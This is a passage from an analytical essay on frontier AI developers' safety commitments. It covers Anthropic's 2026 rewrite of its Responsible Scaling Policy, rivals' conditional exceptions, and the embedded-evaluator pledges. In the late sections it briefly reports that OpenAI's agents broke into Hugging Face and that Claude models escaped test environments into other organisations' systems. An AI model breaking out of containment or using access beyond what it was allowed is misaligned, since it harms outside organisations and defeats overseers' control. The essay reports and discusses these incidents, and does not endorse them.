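The model also assumes that the danger depends only on the leading firm. When two firms are level and one races, the other cannot reduce the risk by pausing, whereas in the five-developer example each firm can reduce it alone. The assumption suits a danger that appears only in the world's most capable system, where a firm that is behind gains little safety by slowing down.

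## What developers have committed to do alone

For more than two years Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a public policy of stopping development if it could not make its models safe enough. It withdrew this promise in February 2026, saying that its rivals might not stop too. The dispute that followed involved many of the same issues as the theoretical models of racing and restraint, but it concerned a real company's reasons and record.

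### The promise to pause

Anthropic made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the change, describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless Anthropic's safeguards keep the risk acceptably low.

The policy tied safeguards to levels of model ability. If a model could significantly help someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections against misuse by customers and theft by criminals. If a model could dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic had to secure it against theft by hackers working for states. The company wrote that it believed such safeguards were achievable with enough investment and planning.

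According to Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the 2023 policy already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly malicious developer rushing towards global catastrophe. Anthropic widened this exception in the policy's second version, in October 2024. If a rival passed one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because it would then be adding little to the danger. Krueger calls this kind of reasoning about marginal risk an excuse. If Anthropic did lower its safeguards, it would also admit how dangerous AI had become, including its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

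### The change of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

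The displacement argument is about delay, so it is no reason for a company to drop safeguards it can add while still competing. When the risks are small and independent, rivals' carelessness barely reduces the value of these safeguards.

Anthropic still promises, whatever other developers do, to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons. It used to require itself to secure its most capable future models against state hackers, but now recommends this security to the whole industry.

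A separate argument for making that kind of security conditional on rivals' security is that theft can follow the weakest-link rule. A government that wants to misuse a powerful model can steal it from the developer with the weakest security, so one company's security protects the public very little if a rival leaves an equally capable model exposed. This argument does not apply to a company whose model is clearly the best, since a thief could not get an equally capable model elsewhere.

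Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the new version. It had expected its thresholds to produce agreement about the danger, but found it hard to tell when a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Governments had acted slowly. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the safeguards alone. RAND had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had put the ASL-3 protections in place by itself in May 2025, though, at what it considered a reasonable cost.

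### Commitments that depend on competitors

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, describes three situations in which competitors' conduct changes what Anthropic must do.

| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as long as that takes, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead |
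| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

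A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled and AI doing the research is probably part of the reason. Neither commitment to delay applies to a less capable model, even one that could help someone make a weapon.

Anthropic's commitment to delay when in the lead applies when a developer gives up least by delaying. A developer that is far ahead can use part of its lead to work on safety, and the obligation ends if it loses that lead. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing leader slows down in much the same way, but in their equilibrium both firms keep restraining themselves once they are level, whereas Anthropic would be free to speed up.

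The promise to match careful competitors is a conditional commitment, which suits a stag hunt. But it binds Anthropic only if every competitor has strong safeguards. If four competitors each had an independent 80% chance of having them, the chance that all four did would be only 41%. If every developer made this commitment and no other, they could all stay careless without breaking it, because nobody would have to go first. The commitment for a developer in the lead partly fixes this by requiring a company that is clearly ahead to go first.

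None of Anthropic's commitments to delay applies when a close rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic gave that case as its reason for rewriting the policy, so the omission is almost certainly deliberate. The commitments also don't apply when Anthropic suspects, but cannot show, that its rivals are careful or that it has a long lead.

In these cases Anthropic must still carry out its unconditional plans. If it judges that the industry is creating a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead partly by the risk that rivals create anyway, it must also publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board must approve it, as must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the company's directors. These rules allow Anthropic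 to use the argument but make it hard to do so in secret.

The appendix also says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances. When Anthropic (2026) revised the wording in April, it explained that it had always been free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The clause makes clear that the policy does not forbid extra caution. But it gives little assurance to a rival deciding whether to slow down, because Anthropic could strongly consider a pause, decide against it, and still meet the commitment.

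### Similar exceptions at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Other developers had already made their safeguards depend on what their rivals did. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its measures would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection, and that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did the same.

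OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 was more specific. If a rival released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own requirements, but it first had to confirm that this had happened, acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to stay more protective than the rival. If two companies both followed this rule, only the more careful one could relax its requirements, and only to a level still above the other's. The two therefore could not keep lowering their requirements in response to each other.

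Anthropic's new policy instead sets a fixed minimum for safeguards and strengthens them from there if rivals are careful or if Anthropic has a clear lead. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. The old policy started from strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if rivals were careless. The two rules can lead to the same safeguards when everyone knows what the rivals are doing. When Anthropic is unsure, the old rule kept the stronger safeguards in place, while the new one leaves the weaker ones.

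### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky led the work on the new version. In 2023 he had helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, develop the idea of such policies. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which he wrote for himself and not for Anthropic, Karnofsky (2026) says that a voluntary pause was never one of the main aims. He wanted the policies to push companies into building safeguards quickly, to test measures that governments might later require, and to bring people closer to agreement about the dangers. In its original proposal, METR suggested that companies include an escape clause in case less cautious developers rushed ahead.

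He argues that the old promise distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause alone, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards would be ready in time. He doesn't think the company judged unreasonably, but he disliked working under that pressure. The expected-utility calculations for a single safeguard leave out this effect, since they take the probability of a catastrophe as given. A company's own measurement of the danger becomes less reliable when finding a high level of danger would seriously hurt the company. Version 3.4 reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a company in the lead would still have to delay after declaring a model highly capable, and would have the same motive not to declare it.

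Karnofsky also doubts that a lone pause would alert anyone. He expects a long "grey zone", in which a company can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high, and thinks a company that paused during it would seem to be raising a false alarm. But he accepts that pausing alone to raise the alarm could one day be Anthropic's best option, depending on the evidence and the politics at the time.

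In his experience, targets motivate a company when they are ambitious but achievable. His main example is resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Making a model resistant required help from people across the company, many of whom had other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have managed it without something like the policy. He is unsure whether it was worth the effort. On security, he thinks the old policy may have drawn attention to a few impressive measures and away from routine ones. These are an insider's judgements, and there is no similar company without a policy to compare against, but they are among the few first-hand accounts of what a commitment changed.

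Karnofsky's least convincing argument concerns the kind of game the developers are playing. He strongly denies that it is a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the leaders, which he doesn't name, would see a pause as an opportunity instead of a warning. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also see an opportunity, since each player gains by exploiting another's restraint. Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma depends on whether those companies would rather have everyone slow down than have everyone race. If they would, an enforceable agreement could benefit them all. If they think the danger is slight, they have no reason to want an agreement, and only a government could slow them down. Karnofsky writes that he does not regard the race as a coordination problem, which suggests he thinks they would prefer to race. That view is in some tension with the policy he helped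 to write, which refers to a "collective action problem".

### The charge of a broken promise

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is among the critics who think Anthropic broke its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he welcomes the company's decision to announce the change instead of quietly ignoring the promise later. But he says people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it makes future coordination harder between companies and with governments.

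He quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, like Ulysses tied to the mast. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held to account for making the promise. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had once rebuked a critic for doubting that the policy made clear when the company would pause. After the change, Hubinger maintained that he had claimed only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never change them.

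Anthropic was not facing a required pause when it withdrew the promise in February 2026. But by Karnofsky's account, the company's leaders already saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have the required security by then without a pause or something close to one. Anthropic had earlier taken on the smaller burden of the ASL-3 protections.

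Williams and Freund were also unhappy at first but came to see the change more favourably. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and fallen behind, or kept it on paper and later used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. They think it was better to drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about the risks, particularly as they had doubted that Anthropic would pause. They still see a loss, because a company that stops work at great expense shows that it believes the danger is serious. They don't expect the same reaction when a company publishes a report admitting a high risk but releases the model anyway.

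They also suggest promises that Anthropic could have made regardless of what its rivals did, such as a minimum number of staff or level of spending for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases any model above a certain level of capability. Competition is a weak argument against measures that burden a developer so little.

The critics' complaint matters for coordination as well as honour. In a stag hunt, a conditional promise is useful only if rivals believe it, and a developer that rewrites one demanding promise gives them a reason to discount later ones, including the commitments in the appendix on competitors. However, a promise that insiders expected to collapse under pressure did not give rivals much assurance either. Mowshowitz goes further and says that Anthropic is now willing to reach the dangerous thresholds before anyone else unless others have explicitly committed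 to hold back. That is too strong when Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead, because it still promises to delay in that case, but it is fair when the lead is narrow.

### The pledge of embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for slower development of the most advanced models. The Indian news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Placing evaluators was the only step Anthropic committed to take without waiting for others, and it could do so without slowing down. On the same day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would also bring in evaluators.

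An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who can see roughly what an employee can see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only a finished model, shortly before release, miss dangers that arise while a company is still training it or using it internally. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to benefit from this conclusion, but its leading example is a real incident. That summer, OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, long before any test of a finished product could have caught the problem.

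Evaluators could also help with the assurance problem. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors depends on strong evidence of what those competitors are doing, and trusted outside evaluators working inside each company could supply it without revealing trade secrets. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, openness about internal progress also makes mutual restraint easier. To provide this assurance, evaluators need wide access and the freedom to publish what they find.

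Anthropic first appointed the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess. The next appointment was a better test of the pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which would publish its risk assessments. This is substantially what Amodei had promised, though that judgment so far rests on Anthropic's own description of the access.

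In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, according to a CNBC article reprinted by Formosa Deportiva, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI said they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, employees who fear for their jobs are unlikely to tell evaluators much.

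On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI for its choice of assessors and for acting voluntarily, but concludes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI called the agreements a first phase, so it may yet keep the promise in full, but by late November it had kept it only in part.

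### Whether rivals followed

A developer that is the first to invest in safety can gain if enough rivals follow, but its restraint can backfire if rivals respond by taking more risks. Since 2023, rivals have appeared to follow another developer's lead in several cases, but in almost all of them they also had another reason to act as they did.

Anthropic says it encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt safety policies like its own within a few months. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and DeepMind followed in May 2024. Williams and Freund count 11 companies in all that have followed Anthropic. The order of events is consistent with imitation, but METR and Karnofsky had been promoting the idea since 2023, and governments were asking for something similar. DeepMind published its framework days before a summit in Seoul where companies promised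 to produce such documents. Anthropic noted in its 2025 policy that the document helped it meet commitments made at the White House and in Seoul.

California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frameworks of this kind, so a company that adopts one now may simply be obeying the law. Anthropic may deserve some credit for that too. Williams and Freund say that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for these laws. If so, a developer that shows legislators a measure is practical can influence even rivals that would never have copied it voluntarily. Karnofsky similarly says that, in the current political climate, governments find it much easier to require what companies already do.

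Publishing a policy takes little effort, so safeguards that cost money and annoy customers would be stronger evidence that developers imitate each other. Anthropic says some companies have installed filters similar to its own, which are meant to block help with biological weapons. But several developers' models reached the relevant level of ability at around the same time, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* links the extra safeguards that companies adopted in 2025 to worrying test results. Each company could have installed the filters in response to its own tests, even if Anthropic had done nothing.

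Altman's pledge is the clearest case of a direct response, because he made it within a day to answer Amodei's. Both companies had also just had embarrassing incidents. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. At the end of September, both companies joined much of the industry in signing a voluntary accord at the White House, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI did not take the more demanding step of signing its agreements until November. It presented them as fulfilling the accord and, according to Mowshowitz, did not mention Altman's pledge.

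Companies may also imitate lower standards. Williams and Freund worry that others will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding the new reports that Anthropic introduced. DeepMind and OpenAI cannot have copied from that version their exceptions for when rivals are careless, since they published them a year earlier. Both published them within months of Anthropic's decision to widen its own exception in October 2024, but this is weak evidence of imitation because METR had recommended such clauses to all developers in 2023.

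The sums are weak evidence of whether a company would accept a serious loss. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. For Anthropic, $200 million a year is roughly one day's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Embedded evaluators also expose a company to risks that matter more than the spending but are harder to measure in dollars, such as the chance that they will publish something damaging or object to a release.

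There is even less evidence about displacement. Anthropic's case against pausing alone rests on a forecast of what rivals would do, and Karnofsky does not name the companies he has in mind. Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 is evidence only about safeguards. The company adopted them in May 2025 and was worth over $1 trillion 18 months later, so they did not drive it out of the market. It may still have lost some customers to less careful rivals. Finding out would require knowing how many customers switched because of the filters, where they went, and whether they used the new models for anything the old ones would have refused.
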